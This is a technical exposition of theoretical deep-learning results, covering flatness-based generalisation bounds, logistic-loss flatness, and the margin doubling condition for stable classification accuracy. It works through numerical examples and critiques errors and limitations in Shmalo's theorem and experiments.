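| α | Data within 0.1 of the surface | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | n^(−0.014) | n^(−0.06) |
| 1 | 10% | n^(−0.04) | n^(−0.18) |
| 5 | 0.001% | n^(−0.10) | n^(−0.53) |

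Both bounds improve as the data move inwards, but the gap between them stays wide. Liang and colleagues attribute this gap to their upper bound, which does not account for any limit on the neurons in the shallow part.

The extreme case is data on the surface of the sphere itself, where a hyperplane can cut off any single point. A network can then use one neuron per training point. To reach a label y at its point, a neuron needs cₖhₖ = |y|, and since Pₖ = 1/n, it adds only √2·|y|/n² to the weighted sum. With n neurons the total is at most √2·D/n, where D is the largest label, so memorising gets cheaper as the data set grows. Liang and colleagues prove that a network with at most n neurons can fit any labels on distinct points of the sphere with

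λ_max ≤ 1 + (D² + 2)/n.

For 1,000 points with labels between −1 and 1, this is 1.003, so the fit satisfies the condition for step sizes up to about 1.99. With one input, fitting noisy labels exactly would need a step size of order one millionth. Therefore, no bound that follows from flatness alone can hold for every data distribution. The VC dimension concerns whether a network can label some set of points in every way, whereas the question here is whether a stable network can do so for the given data.

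Data with a low-dimensional structure are harder to memorise. If the inputs lie on a few m-dimensional balls in a d-dimensional space, only the component of a neuron's weight vector along a given ball matters on that ball, and on a line every hyperplane reduces to a single breakpoint. The upper bound on the generalisation gap is then of order n^(−1/(2m+4)), with m replacing d in the exponent, although the constants may still depend on d. In experiments with data on 20 lines, the error fell at nearly the same rate whether the surrounding space had 10 or 500 dimensions.

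Liang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of data in 50 dimensions, with noise of variance 1. On the sphere, most neurons were active on less than 10% of the data, and the squared error against the true function was 1.02. On 20 lines, many neurons were active on 10% to 40% of the data, and the error was 0.07. They then trained networks on 30,000 MNIST images and on 30,000 Gaussian random inputs, with labels from the same true function. The network trained on Gaussian inputs soon fitted the noise, while the one trained on MNIST images did not do so for tens of thousands of steps. The MNIST network's errors were larger on images of low depth, as the theory predicts. MNIST images lie only approximately near low-dimensional sets, so the theorem does not cover them.

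### Classification with logistic loss

All the bounds on stable minima above use the squared loss, but classifiers usually train with the logistic loss or its multi-class extension, cross-entropy. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). With this loss, the curvature from an example is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to one of the classes. This factor is 0.25 when the score f(x) is 0, 0.0066 when it is 5 and 0.000045 when it is 10. A network can therefore flatten the loss by making confident predictions, whether or not they are correct.

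*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (Qiao and Wang, 2025) makes this precise for networks with a one-dimensional input. For n evenly spaced points with any labels, Qiao and Wang construct a network that fits every label with a score of size γ and has λ_max at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). With 100 points and γ = 20, this expression is about 0.0004. Raising γ makes the network arbitrarily flat while it still fits every label, including noisy ones.

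They recover a guarantee only for part of the input range. A weighted limit on the change of slope still holds between the leftmost and rightmost inputs where the true probabilities are uncertain, provided that the network's average loss on new labels approaches the best possible value as the data grow, however slowly. If the network also fits the training data there at least as well as the true function does, its excess loss falls like n^(−2/5), which is close to the best possible rate. In their experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not end up at the overconfident solutions, especially with many data points. Flatness alone can't explain this, because the overconfident solutions also satisfy the flatness condition.

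## Guaranteeing that accuracy holds as the loss falls

A network can lose accuracy on its own training examples while its loss on them goes down. Berlyand, Jabin and Safsten (2020), in *Stability for the Training of Deep Neural Networks and Other Classifiers*, describe 1,000 points in two classes on which the loss falls from 0.1845 to 0.1772 while accuracy falls from 95% to 79.8%. They look for conditions that rule this out.

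### How a small cluster lowers accuracy

The classification margin δX of a point is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so the network classifies the point correctly when δX is positive. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on a point is log(1 + e^(−δX)), using natural logarithms. The loss is 0.049 at a margin of 3, 0.693 at a margin of 0 and 3.049 at a margin of −3.

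Before the accuracy falls, most margins in the example are positive and a small group lies near −0.6. The table uses a simplified set of margins that gives the same losses and accuracies.

| Points | Margin before | Margin after | Total loss before | Total loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.6 | −0.08 | 51.87 | 36.70 |
| 152 | 0.28 | −0.08 | 85.56 | 111.56 |
| 798 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 47.11 | 28.90 |
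| All 1,000 | | | 184.54 | 177.16 |

The 152 points in the second row move by only 0.36, but this misclassifies them all and adds 26 to the total loss. Improvements in the other two groups lower it by 33. Accuracy drops by 15 percentage points because those 152 margins were clustered just above zero. Shmalo found a similar pattern in a small trained network, where two small clusters of margins, one on each side of zero, merged below zero over the first ten epochs.

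With three or more classes, the loss on a single point can fall even as the network goes from classifying it correctly to misclassifying it. In an example from Berlyand and colleagues, the network first gives the correct class probability 0.4 and two other classes 0.3 each. If these probabilities change to 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05, the loss on the point falls from 0.92 to 0.80, but the network now picks the second class.

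### From accuracy to loss and back

A low loss does guarantee high accuracy. The network turns its scores X₁, X₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives the correct class the probability

1 / (1 + Σ e^(X_k − X_correct)),

where the sum runs over the other classes. The highest-scoring of these contributes e^(−δX) by itself, so the probability is at most 1/(1 + e^(−δX)) and the loss on the point is at least log(1 + e^(−δX)). For a misclassified point δX is zero or negative, so the loss is at least log 2. Averaging over the training set gives

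1 − accuracy ≤ loss / log 2.

At a loss of 0.1845, up to 26.6% of the points can be misclassified. The fall to 79.8% accuracy is within this limit.

Berlyand and colleagues and Shmalo use the inequality as the last link of a chain:

high accuracy now → small loss now → small loss later → high accuracy later.

The second link holds if training lowers the loss. The first is harder to establish because high accuracy doesn't imply a small loss. One misclassified point with a margin of −200 among 1,000 points adds 0.2 to the average loss. The loss can also be large because many points have margins barely above zero. In a task with ten classes, a network whose scores are all nearly equal has a loss of about log 10 ≈ 2.30, even if it ranks the correct class first every time.

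Networks trained from very small initial weights pass through such a state. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, found that the accuracy of these networks rises quickly, then drops and recovers only much later. They saw this on both training and test data, in ReLU networks on MNIST and in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The early rise happens while the loss barely changes, and accuracy is lowest at about the time the loss starts to fall noticeably. For a simple synthetic task, they prove that accuracy rises to 100%, falls to 0 and later returns to 100% for good.

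The stability theorems therefore assume more than high accuracy at the starting time t₀. All but a small share δ₀ of the points must have margins above some η, and no point may have a margin below −ξ, where ξ is small. The theorems also need a condition that keeps the remaining margins, which lie between −ξ and η, from crowding around zero.

### The doubling condition on margins

Take an interval I of margins centred on zero and widen it by a factor κ. The doubling condition requires the wider interval κI to hold at least 1 + σ times as many points, unless it already holds a share δ of the data:

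share(κI) ≥ min(δ, (1 + σ) · share(I)).

In Shmalo's version, the condition covers intervals of width ℓ, ℓκ, ℓκ² and so on, up to β.

The simplified example fails the condition. The intervals from −0.6 to 0.6 and from −1.2 to 1.2 each contain 202 points, so the condition can hold only if δ is at most 0.202. But the theorems also require the share of points with margins of η or less to be below δ, and that share is at least 0.202 for any η above 0.28. Berlyand and colleagues conclude that the original margins fail too, because 4.7% of them lie between −1 and −0.2 and an interval twice as wide contains no more.

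When the condition holds, it limits the loss. Suppose that κ = 2, σ = 0.9, η = 18 and δ₀ = 0.2, as in an example by Shmalo, and that no margin is below −0.57. Fewer than 20% of the points have margins of 18 or less, so at most 20% have margins between −9.12 and 9.12. Each halving of this interval divides the limit by 1.9, so at most 10.5% of the points have margins within 4.56 of zero, 5.5% within 2.28, 2.9% within 1.14 and 1.5% within 0.57. The loss is largest when the margins are as low as these limits allow.

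| Margin | Share in the worst case | Loss per point | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.57 | 1.53% | 1.018 | 0.0156 |
| 0.57 | 1.38% | 0.448 | 0.0062 |
| 1.14 | 2.62% | 0.277 | 0.0073 |
| 2.28 | 4.99% | 0.097 | 0.0049 |
| 4.56 | 9.47% | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| 18 | 80% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The total is 0.035. Dividing by log 2 gives 0.05, so accuracy stays at 95% or more as long as the loss does not exceed its starting value.

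Berlyand and colleagues also prove a sharper theorem under a different condition. In the condition's main case, for any interval that starts at the smallest margin, the share of margins in the lower half may be at most Λ times the square of the share in the whole interval. Their proof needs 3Λ times the loss to be below 1. The margins in their example require a Λ of at least 18, and 3 × 18 × 0.1845 is about 10, so the theorem does not apply. The new condition also has to hold throughout the rest of training, while the doubling condition has to hold only at t₀.

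### Slabs and truncated slabs

Margins depend on the network, so a condition on them cannot be checked before training. Berlyand and colleagues therefore look for a condition on the data. An interval of margins corresponds to slabs in the input space. A slab of width w around a point s is the space between two parallel hyperplanes, the set of inputs x with

|(x − s)·u| ≤ w/2,

where u is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the hyperplanes. A truncated slab is the part of a slab that also satisfies a finite number of inequalities v·x ≤ t. Widening a truncated slab moves its two parallel walls and leaves the cuts where they are. The doubling condition on the data is the inequality from the last subsection with truncated slabs in place of intervals.

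Data fail the condition when a small part of them is flat. If 3% of the points lie on a short line segment, a thin slab around the segment can hold all of these points, and widening it a little adds none. When the data are curved, widening the slab does add points. Suppose the points spread evenly along the curve x₂ = x₁² and the slab is centered on the x₁ axis, which touches the curve at the origin. A slab of width w holds the points with |x₁| up to √(w/2), so doubling its width multiplies their number by √2, which gives σ = 0.41. Berlyand and colleagues prove that data spread evenly over a smooth surface satisfy the condition if the surface has no flat parts in a suitable sense. A circle in three-dimensional space doesn't qualify, since it lies in a plane.

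Their version of the condition lets the range of widths depend on the slab, so it may hold only for extremely thin slabs. It also ignores slabs that hold less than a residual share m₀ of the data, because a thin enough slab around one point still holds only that point when widened. Shmalo points out two problems. The theory gives no way to turn the separate ranges into a range for the margins, so η has no known limit, and the residual share can double with every neuron. In a network with 16 neurons and two classes, it grows by a factor of 2¹⁶ × 2 = 131,072. With 60,000 training points, a residual share of one point becomes more than twice the whole data set.

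Shmalo's uniform doubling condition removes both problems by fixing one smallest width ℓ and one largest width β for all slabs, so it needs no residual share. It applies only to slabs cut by a chosen family L of truncation sets.

### Following the condition back through a layer

The diamond network shows where the cuts come from. Suppose its first layer feeds a single score, s = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The margin is s for the first class and −s for the second. It lies within r of zero when |x₁| + |x₂| is between 1 − r and 1 + r.

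In the space of first-layer outputs, this is one slab around the line y₁ + y₂ = 1. Its preimage in the input space has four pieces, one in each quadrant, because the absolute value reflects the quadrants onto one another. Each piece is a slab of width √2·r truncated at the axes, which are the first layer's boundaries. The four pieces have a total area of 8r for r up to 1, so if points fill the plane evenly, the number of points in them doubles when r doubles.

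Suppose the data satisfy the doubling condition on each strip. If one of the four widened strips holds a share δ of the data, the four together hold at least that share. Otherwise, widening multiplies the amount of data in each strip, and so the total, by at least 1 + σ. The doubling condition therefore carries over from the inputs to the first layer's outputs. A point exactly on an axis belongs to two strips, which can halve σ, but for almost all weights there are no such points.

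The same step works for every layer:

1. An affine map pulls a slab back to another slab, with a different direction and width.
2. The absolute value pulls a slab back to one truncated slab for each combination of signs, cut by the coordinate planes.
3. Earlier layers pull these cuts back too, and add their own.

The last step leaves one truncated slab in each activation region that the interval of margins reaches. The slabs' cuts come from the truncation set, the boundaries traced back to the input space earlier. So the data must satisfy the doubling condition for slabs cut by the network's own truncation set.

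With more than two classes, further cuts occur where the highest-scoring wrong class changes, because the margin is affine only while that class stays the same. Shmalo's proof treats these cases separately but leaves the cuts out of the truncation set.

**ReLU.** The argument fails for ReLU, which can map a large set of inputs to one point. In the ReLU version, the whole negative quadrant goes to (0, 0). If 5% of the data lie there, they all get the same score, however widely they are spread. With a bias of −0.01 instead of −1 in s, they would all have a margin of 0.01 or −0.01, forming the kind of cluster that the condition should exclude. The preimage of a thin slab around (0, 0) contains the entire quadrant, so a condition on thin slabs in the input space can't limit how much data the preimage contains. Berlyand and colleagues conjecture that their theorem extends to piecewise-linear activations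 that send only finitely many values to any one output. They think it likely that a stricter condition on the data could also cover ReLU.

Leaky ReLU is one-to-one, so each piece of the preimage is a truncated slab, but the widths differ. With ε = 0.1, a strip in the negative quadrant is ten times as wide as the matching strip in the positive quadrant. Shmalo's extension accounts for this by multiplying β by the smallest slope of the activation and ℓ by the largest. In a network with four such layers, the upper end of the range of widths that the proof guarantees falls by a factor of at least 10,000. For activations with several kinks, the outputs at neighbouring kinks must also be more than 2κβ apart.

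### Shmalo's theorem

The theorem, numbered 3.6, covers networks with absolute-value activations. It uses two numbers, d_min and d_max, to describe how much the network stretches distances. Shmalo defines them as the squares of the smallest and largest nonzero singular values of the product of all the weight matrices. A matrix's smallest and largest nonzero singular values are the smallest and largest factors by which it changes the length of a vector, among vectors perpendicular to those it maps to zero.

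Suppose the data satisfy the uniform doubling condition with constants κ, σ, δ, β and ℓ and a family L, and that at time t₀:

- the network's truncation set belongs to L;
- d_min β/2 ≥ η;
- more than a share 1 − δ₀ of the points have margins above η, with δ₀ < δ;
- no point has a margin below −ξ′, for some ξ′ < η between d_min ℓ and d_max ℓ.

Then for almost all such networks there is a constant C₂ such that, at every time t ≥ t₀,

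loss(t) ≤ C₂ log 2 and accuracy(t) ≥ 1 − C₂.

"Almost all" excludes networks with a training point exactly on a boundary. C₂ depends on the constants above, on η and δ₀, and on the number of classes.

| Constant | Meaning | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| κ | Factor by which a slab widens | The guarantee is best when 1 + σ is close to κ or above it |
| σ | Required growth in the number of points | Larger values leave fewer points near zero |
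| δ | Share of the data beyond which a slab need not grow | Has to exceed δ₀ |
| β | Largest width | Limits η, since η ≤ d_min β/2 |
| ℓ | Smallest width | A smaller ℓ lowers the loss allowed near zero, but fewer networks meet the last condition |

In Shmalo's example there are two classes, with δ₀ = 0.2, η = 18, κ = 2, σ = 0.9, ℓ = 0.001, d_min = 0.01 and d_max = 800. The constant C₂ must cover every ξ from 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 to 800 × 0.001 = 0.8. The worst ξ is just above 18/32 = 0.5625, where the count in the table of margins gives 0.051. Shmalo reports 0.05 and an accuracy of at least 95%, both of which match this to rounding.

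The printed formula has two mistakes. The theorem finds the number of intervals by dividing a logarithm by κ, but the proof correctly divides by log κ. The formula also multiplies the share of points in each interval by the loss for the next interval out, which makes the result too small. This second error is nearly cancelled because the formula overestimates the shares. With log κ in place of κ, the formula gives 0.0515. Shmalo's limit of 0.015 on the loss is consistent with base-10 logarithms, and in natural logarithms it is 0.035.

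The condition d_min β/2 ≥ η is harder to meet than the rest of the example suggests. With d_min = 0.01 and η = 18, it requires β ≥ 3,600, so the data must satisfy the doubling condition for slabs up to 3,600 wide. By comparison, two MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most √784 = 28 apart.

### Cells that hold little data

Slabs as wide as this cover everything. Consider one cell of the network's truncation set, which is one activation region, and let m be the share of the data in it. Once a slab covers all the data in the cell, widening it adds nothing. The condition then reads

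m ≥ min(δ, (1 + σ)m),

which is true only if m = 0 or m ≥ δ. Every cell must therefore be empty or hold at least a share δ of the data.

In the example, δ must exceed δ₀ = 0.2, so each cell that contains data must hold more than 20% of it, and at most four cells can contain data. This limit applies to every data set less than about 1,000 across, however large the network. The diamond network would need at least 12 of its 16 regions to contain no data. A network that meets the condition computes at most four affine functions on its training data, and most networks worth training need more.

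The theorem's accuracy guarantee remains very weak even with smaller slabs. With β = 1 and d_min = 0.01, η can be at most 0.005. Points with margins just above 0.005 have almost the same loss as points with margin zero, so C₂ is at least 0.996 and the guaranteed accuracy is at most 0.4%.

Shmalo notices part of this problem and explains in Remark 6.3 that two parallel or almost parallel cuts less than β apart can confine a slab, so that widening it adds no data. No data set satisfies the condition for all truncation sets, so Shmalo restricts these sets to the family L. But the argument above needs no parallel cuts, because the data are bounded. Restricting L therefore leaves only networks with very few occupied cells.

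Thin slabs pose a similar difficulty. A slab that holds one of 1,000 points at width 0.001 must hold at least two at width 0.002. If the 1,000 points are scattered over a square of side 1, some slab at the edge of the data will almost certainly fail this test.

The condition is stronger than the proof requires. The proof uses only the slabs around margin zero, and only the growth of their total, so a small cell could fail the condition as long as the others compensated. Shmalo makes this point when arguing that the truncations may not matter much in practice. But the network determines which slabs lie around margin zero, so a condition on their total would be the doubling condition on margins again, which does not concern the data alone.

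### Slopes that differ between regions

The numbers d_min and d_max come from the plain product of the weight matrices, as if the network had no activations. But each activation region has its own slope. Take a network with two inputs, two absolute-value neurons and one score, no biases, and the weights

W₁ = [[1, 0], [1, 0.1]] and W₂ = [1, −1].

The score is |x₁| − |x₁ + 0.1x₂|. The product W₂W₁ is [0, −0.1], whose only nonzero singular value is 0.1.

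| Signs of the pre-activations | Slope of the score | Length |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | (0, −0.1) | 0.1 |
| (−, −) | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| (+, −) | (2, 0.1) | 2.0025 |
| (−, +) | (−2, −0.1) | 2.0025 |

The score is zero on the line x₂ = 0 in the regions with equal signs and on the line x₂ = −20x₁ in the regions with opposite signs. An interval of scores 0.1 wide corresponds to a strip 1 wide around the first line and 0.05 wide around the second. The plain product accounts only for the first strip.

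Suppose the data satisfy the doubling condition for slabs between 0.001 and 1 wide. The first line then gives the condition for score intervals between 0.0001 and 0.1 wide, and the second gives it for intervals between about 0.002 and 2 wide. The two ranges overlap only between about 0.002 and 0.1. The theorem would therefore need to replace d_min and d_max with the smallest and largest slopes of the margin over all the regions that the zero-margin set passes through.

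Shmalo's condition isn't quite enough because it covers only the widths ℓ, ℓκ, ℓκ² and so on. The two slopes differ by a factor of about 20, which is not a power of 2, so the widths tested around one line never match those tested around the other. The proof adds up the strips at a common interval of scores, so the data would need to satisfy the condition at every width between ℓ and β. Regions where the margin has slope zero must also be excluded, since the margin is constant on each of them. With more regions, the smallest slope is usually smaller, which requires wider slabs.

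The squares in d_min and d_max are a separate error. Shmalo correctly states in Lemma 6.3 that a matrix stretches lengths by its singular values, but the next lemma multiplies the widths of slabs by the squares of those values. In the example, d_min = 0.01 corresponds to a singular value of 0.1, so the required width is 360 rather than 3,600. The singular value for d_max = 800 is 28.3, which lowers the largest ξ from 0.8 to 0.028. Both corrections help, but 360 is still much wider than MNIST, and the argument about cells still holds. When d_min is above 1, correcting it makes the limit on η stricter. For example, if d_min is 700, the singular value is 26.5, and the limit for slabs 0.1 wide falls from η = 35 to η = 1.3.

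### What the proof uses about training

The proof's only assumption about training is that the loss at time t is no higher than the loss at t₀. The conditions on the network have to hold only at t₀, and the weights can change in any way between the two times. The guarantee therefore applies to any training algorithm. If the loss temporarily rises above its starting value, the guarantee stops holding until the loss falls back to that value or lower. If the loss rose to 0.1, for example, the inequality would guarantee an accuracy of only 85.6%.

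This also means that anyone who has the network at t₀ can skip the doubling condition and bound the error by dividing the loss at t₀ by log 2. In one of Shmalo's trained networks, which classified 98% of its 1,000 training points correctly, the doubling condition on margins gave a constant of 0.047, which guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. The measured loss was 0.015, which alone guarantees 97.8% if it was computed with natural logarithms and 95.0% if with base 10. Shmalo accepts that the loss contains all the necessary information once training has started. The condition on the data was meant to give a guarantee in advance, but the theorem still requires the margins, the truncation set and the singular values of the network at t₀.

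To raise a small d_min, Shmalo sets the smallest singular values of the weight matrices to zero every few epochs, which often leaves accuracy unchanged. In one example, a single 1,000 × 1,000 layer trained on MNIST, this raised d_min above √700, or about 26. By the theorem's formula, the slabs then need to be only about 1.4 wide for η = 18. In a deeper network, however, pruning the product of the matrices doesn't control the slopes in the separate activation regions.

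Pruning can also change predictions. Berlyand and Shmalo (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, prove that a pruned network still classifies a point correctly if the point's margin before pruning was more than twice the largest change in any score. For example, if no score changes by more than 0.5, the margin falls by at most 1, so every point with a margin above 1 is still classified correctly. This condition can be checked one point at a time and needs no assumption about how the data are distributed.

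## Testing a data set with the doubling condition

One can check a doubling condition on data without a network, so in principle one could use it to choose between data sets before training. In practice, the condition in Shmalo's theorem is infeasible to check, because the number of cuts in a network's truncation set can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Shmalo therefore ignores the cuts and tests whole slabs. In 2020, Berlyand and colleagues had suggested looking for an easier check of this kind that would make stable accuracy likely without guaranteeing it.

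### The simplified test

1. Choose a starting width ℓ, a widening factor κ and a growth rate σ.
2. Pick a random slab of width ℓ and count the data points in it.
3. Widen the slab by the factor κ around the same centre and count again.
4. If the count has grown by at least the factor 1 + σ, repeat step 3. Otherwise stop and record the last width that passed.
5. Do this for many slabs and average the recorded widths.

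Shmalo writes the average as β̄ and uses it to estimate β, the largest width in the theorem. The procedure doesn't use the labels. Shmalo doesn't specify where to centre the slabs, but an empty slab passes every step until it contains a point. Centring each slab on a data point avoids the problem.

**Widening factor and growth rate.** If points fill an area evenly, doubling a slab's width doubles its count, so σ = 1 is the most one can ask for when κ = 2. The theorem's guarantee is best when 1 + σ is close to κ, and Shmalo mostly uses κ = 2 and σ = 0.9, which leaves little room for random variation. A slab with 10 points needs at least 9 new ones to pass. If the data are uniformly random and 10 new points are expected, it gets fewer than 9 about a third of the time. Raising κ to 2.1 lowers that to 23%. Many slabs therefore stop early even in data without clusters.

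A small starting width ℓ improves the theorem's constant but leaves few points in each slab. If 10,000 points are spread evenly over a region 10 wide, a slab of width 0.001 holds about one of them, and the result of the next step is mostly due to chance. Shmalo uses starting widths from 0.0001 to 0.003.

**Number of slabs.** A slab in the plane has a direction and an offset, and 50,000 random slabs cover the possible combinations about as densely as a 224-by-224 grid. The later experiments use up to 2 million slabs, which give denser coverage and average out more of the random variation in each recorded width.

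### A dozen points on a line

On a line, a slab is an interval. Suppose the data set is the points 1, 2, …, 12, with one slab centred on each. With ℓ = 1, κ = 2 and σ = 0.5, each widening must multiply the count by at least 1.5.

| Centre | Counts at widths 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | Recorded width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 12 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 12 | 16 |
| 2 or 11 | 1, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 3 or 10 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 |
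| 4 or 9 | 1, 3, 5, 8, 12, 12 | 16 |
| 5 or 8 | 1, 3, 5, 9, 12 | 8 |
| 6 or 7 | 1, 3, 5, 9, 12 | 8 |

The last count in each row is the one that failed. The average recorded width is 108/12 = 9.

Adding an isolated cluster at 30, 30.1 and 30.2 lowers the average width to 111/15 = 7.4. A slab centred on any of these points contains three points at both width 1 and width 2, so its recorded width is 1. The other twelve slabs stop before they reach the cluster, so their widths don't change.

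The cluster affects the test only weakly. In the theorem, β has to work for every slab the network might use, so the relevant number is the smallest recorded width. The cluster lowers it from 2 to 1, and lowers the average width by only 18%. The smallest width was low even without the cluster, because slabs near the ends of the data run out of points on one side.

The result also depends heavily on σ. With σ = 0.9, all twelve original slabs stop at width 2, because growing from 3 points to 5 is only a factor of 1.67. The average is then 2 without the cluster and 1.8 with it.

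### Shmalo's experiments

All the experiments use two-class data in the plane. For most of them, Shmalo drew a random polynomial curve, put one class above it and the other below, and added noise that pushed some points across. Shmalo trained a separate network, with four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, on each data set. The first three runs in the table trained for 5 epochs, and the last three trained for 10 and used leaky ReLU. The results columns show what happened as β̄ increased from one data set to another.

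| Data sets | Slabs per set | ℓ | κ | σ | Training loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50,000 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.9 | Lower | Higher | Not reported |
| 100 | 50,000 | 0.003 | 2 | 0.9 | Lower | No clear link | Not reported |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.003 | 2 | 0.9 | Lower | Not reported | No clear link |
| 200 | 700,000 | 0.001 | 2.1 | 0.9 | Not reported | Not reported | Higher |
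| 400 | 2,000,000 | 0.0001 | 2.1 | 1 | Not reported | Not reported | Higher |
| 200, harder task | 700,000 | 0.001 | 2.1 | 0.9 | Not reported | Not reported | Higher |

The results for **training loss** are the most consistent. From each of the first three runs, Shmalo kept only the 50 networks with training accuracy closest to the average, so that the networks compared had similar accuracy. Among these, data sets with a larger β̄ gave a lower loss. In the first run, most of the drop came as β̄ rose from 0 to 0.1.

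Shmalo uses the theorem to explain this drop. A larger β allows a larger margin η, and under plausible assumptions the theorem's error bound C₂ falls from 0.12 to 0.06 as η rises from 2 to 16, then levels off. But that calculation sets the stretching factor d_min to about 700, the median value for these networks. The theorem uses the smallest value, so the match between the two curves is only suggestive.

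The first run has another weakness. Its data sets had between 200 and 15,000 points, a random number of which were used for training, and every network trained for the same number of epochs. With a fixed batch size, a larger training set means more weight updates and probably a lower loss. In all the later runs, Shmalo checked that β̄ had no evident link to the number of points, but did not do so for the first run.

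Training accuracy rose with β̄ in the first run but not in the second, where the data sets were closer in size (10,000 to 20,000 points).

Test accuracy did not correlate well with β̄ in the third run, but it correlated positively in the larger runs, where Shmalo fitted straight lines to the results. Test loss also fell as β̄ rose. The differences in β̄ were small, ranging from about 0.015 to 0.021 in the run with 200 data sets. Starting from 0.001, a slab reaches 0.019 after four widenings, so the whole range is less than one further widening.

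The harder task replaced the polynomial with a random weighted sum of products of sines and cosines, which gave a wavy boundary. The training sets had 40,000 to 60,000 points, and most networks got slightly more than 50% of the answers right, barely better than guessing. β̄ still correlated with test loss and test accuracy.

### What the correlations can support

None of these experiments tests whether accuracy stays high. That would require training networks to high accuracy on data sets with low and high β̄, continuing to train them, and counting how often accuracy falls. Shmalo instead measures the loss at the end of a short run and infers stability from it, since a low loss limits the share of misclassified points. For the first run, Shmalo concedes that the losses were not low enough to bound accuracy tightly.

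The theorem assumes that accuracy is already high, which fits the harder task even less well, so something else must explain the correlation there. One possible explanation is the shape of the curve that separates the classes, which affects both how widely the points spread and how hard the boundary is to learn. Multiplying all coordinates and ℓ by ten multiplies β̄ by ten, so β̄ depends directly on spread. A cleaner experiment would vary only the number of small clusters and keep the curve, the spread and the number of points fixed.

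The evidence suggests that, on simple data in the plane, sets with a higher β̄ tend to be easier to learn in a few epochs, but it doesn't show that doubling is the reason.

### The case for ignoring the truncations

The inputs with margins near zero form a union of truncated slabs, possibly millions of them in a large network. The proof requires only that the union as a whole grow by the factor 1 + σ, with each point counted once. Shmalo therefore suggests testing many sets, such as whole slabs, reasoning that the union is more likely to grow as required if more of these sets do.

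This is reasonable if the union resembles a random sample of slabs, but training determines the union. The diamond network shows how the union can differ from such a sample. With s as the network's score, the part of the union in the first quadrant is a strip along the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The whole slab around that segment also extends into two other quadrants, where the network's margins are nowhere near zero except close to the axes. Suppose the strip holds a cluster of 10 points and gains none when its width doubles, while the rest of the slab goes from 10 points to 30. The whole slab then goes from 20 points to 40 and passes, even though the strip still contains the cluster that could make accuracy fall.

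Averaging hides such cases further. Berlyand and colleagues proposed a stricter check for their own condition that searches for the worst case. It covers every truncated slab, or more generally every truncated cylinder with an elliptical cross-section, that holds more than about 0.1% of the data before doubling and at most 1% after. The data satisfy the condition with σ equal to the smallest growth factor among these shapes, minus 1. A single shape with a low growth factor is enough to lower σ, as a guarantee requires.

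### Data with many dimensions

The stricter check requires a lot of computation because describing one shape in n dimensions takes on the order of n² numbers. For images with 784 pixels, that is about 600,000, and a fine grid over that many is impossible. Describing a whole slab takes only 784 numbers, but that is still far too many to cover with random draws.

The random slabs also become less informative. With 784 inputs, a cluster that lies 10 away from the rest of the data is typically only 10/√784, or about 0.36, away along a random direction, so a random slab that contains the cluster will usually contain ordinary points too. A trained network, whose directions aren't random, can find the direction that separates the cluster from the rest.

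Shmalo acknowledges that the check gets harder as the dimension grows, and every experiment uses two-dimensional inputs. In two dimensions, checking 50,000 points against 700,000 slabs means computing 35 billion positions along a line, which takes far less arithmetic than training a network with 3 million weights for ten epochs. It is unknown whether β̄ is related to loss on images.

### Choosing data augmentation

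Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as shifted or rotated images. It can be hard to know which alterations will help. Shmalo proposes computing β̄ for each augmented version of a data set and preferring the version with the highest value, but does not report any experiments.

The simplified test is poorly suited to comparing alterations of a data set. Exact copies of every point would leave β̄ unchanged, since all counts grow by the same factor. Because the test ignores labels, heavy random noise can raise β̄ by filling the gaps between groups of points, even if it blurs the boundary between the classes. Stretching the data, for example by raising the contrast of images, can also raise β̄ without adding any information. Anyone who tries this comparison should at least rescale all versions to the same spread and compare β̄ only between alterations known to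 preserve the labels.

A short trial run on each version compares them more directly, and it gives a loss and a test accuracy. β̄ could be useful only before training, because once training starts, the loss gives the same information about stability.

### Removing small singular values

The theorem requires d_min β/2 ≥ η, but d_min, a squared singular value, is almost zero in most networks unless one removes the smallest singular values.

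Shmalo cites a rule for deciding how many singular values can be removed without harm. It removes every value below 2.858 times the median, and it applies to a square matrix if the small values are only noise. *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory* (Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues, 2023) uses the Marchenko-Pastur law, which gives the range of singular values that a large random matrix would have. For a square N × N layer whose random weights have variance 1/N, the upper end of that range is 2. Removing values below this limit during training greatly reduced the number of weights on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 without lowering accuracy, and accuracy rose in fully connected networks.

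That is not enough for the theorem. A single layer with no singular value below 2 has d_min = 4, so for η = 18, the margin in Shmalo's main example, β would have to be at least 9. The measured widths are far smaller. For β = 0.1, d_min would have to be 360, and for β = 0.02, a typical β̄ in the run with 200 data sets, it would have to be 1,800. The largest squared singular value that Shmalo reports for the networks in the first run is about 1,000.

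Raising d_min also doesn't always have the intended effect. Suppose a single layer computes two scores, X₁ = x₁ and X₂ = 0.99x₁ + 0.001x₂. Its singular values are about 1.41 and 0.0007. Removing the smaller one raises d_min from about 0.0000005 to 1.98, but the margin is still almost exactly 0.01x₁ for inputs of the first class with x₁ > 0, so it changes as slowly as before. The remaining singular value measures how fast the two scores change together, while the margin depends on their difference.

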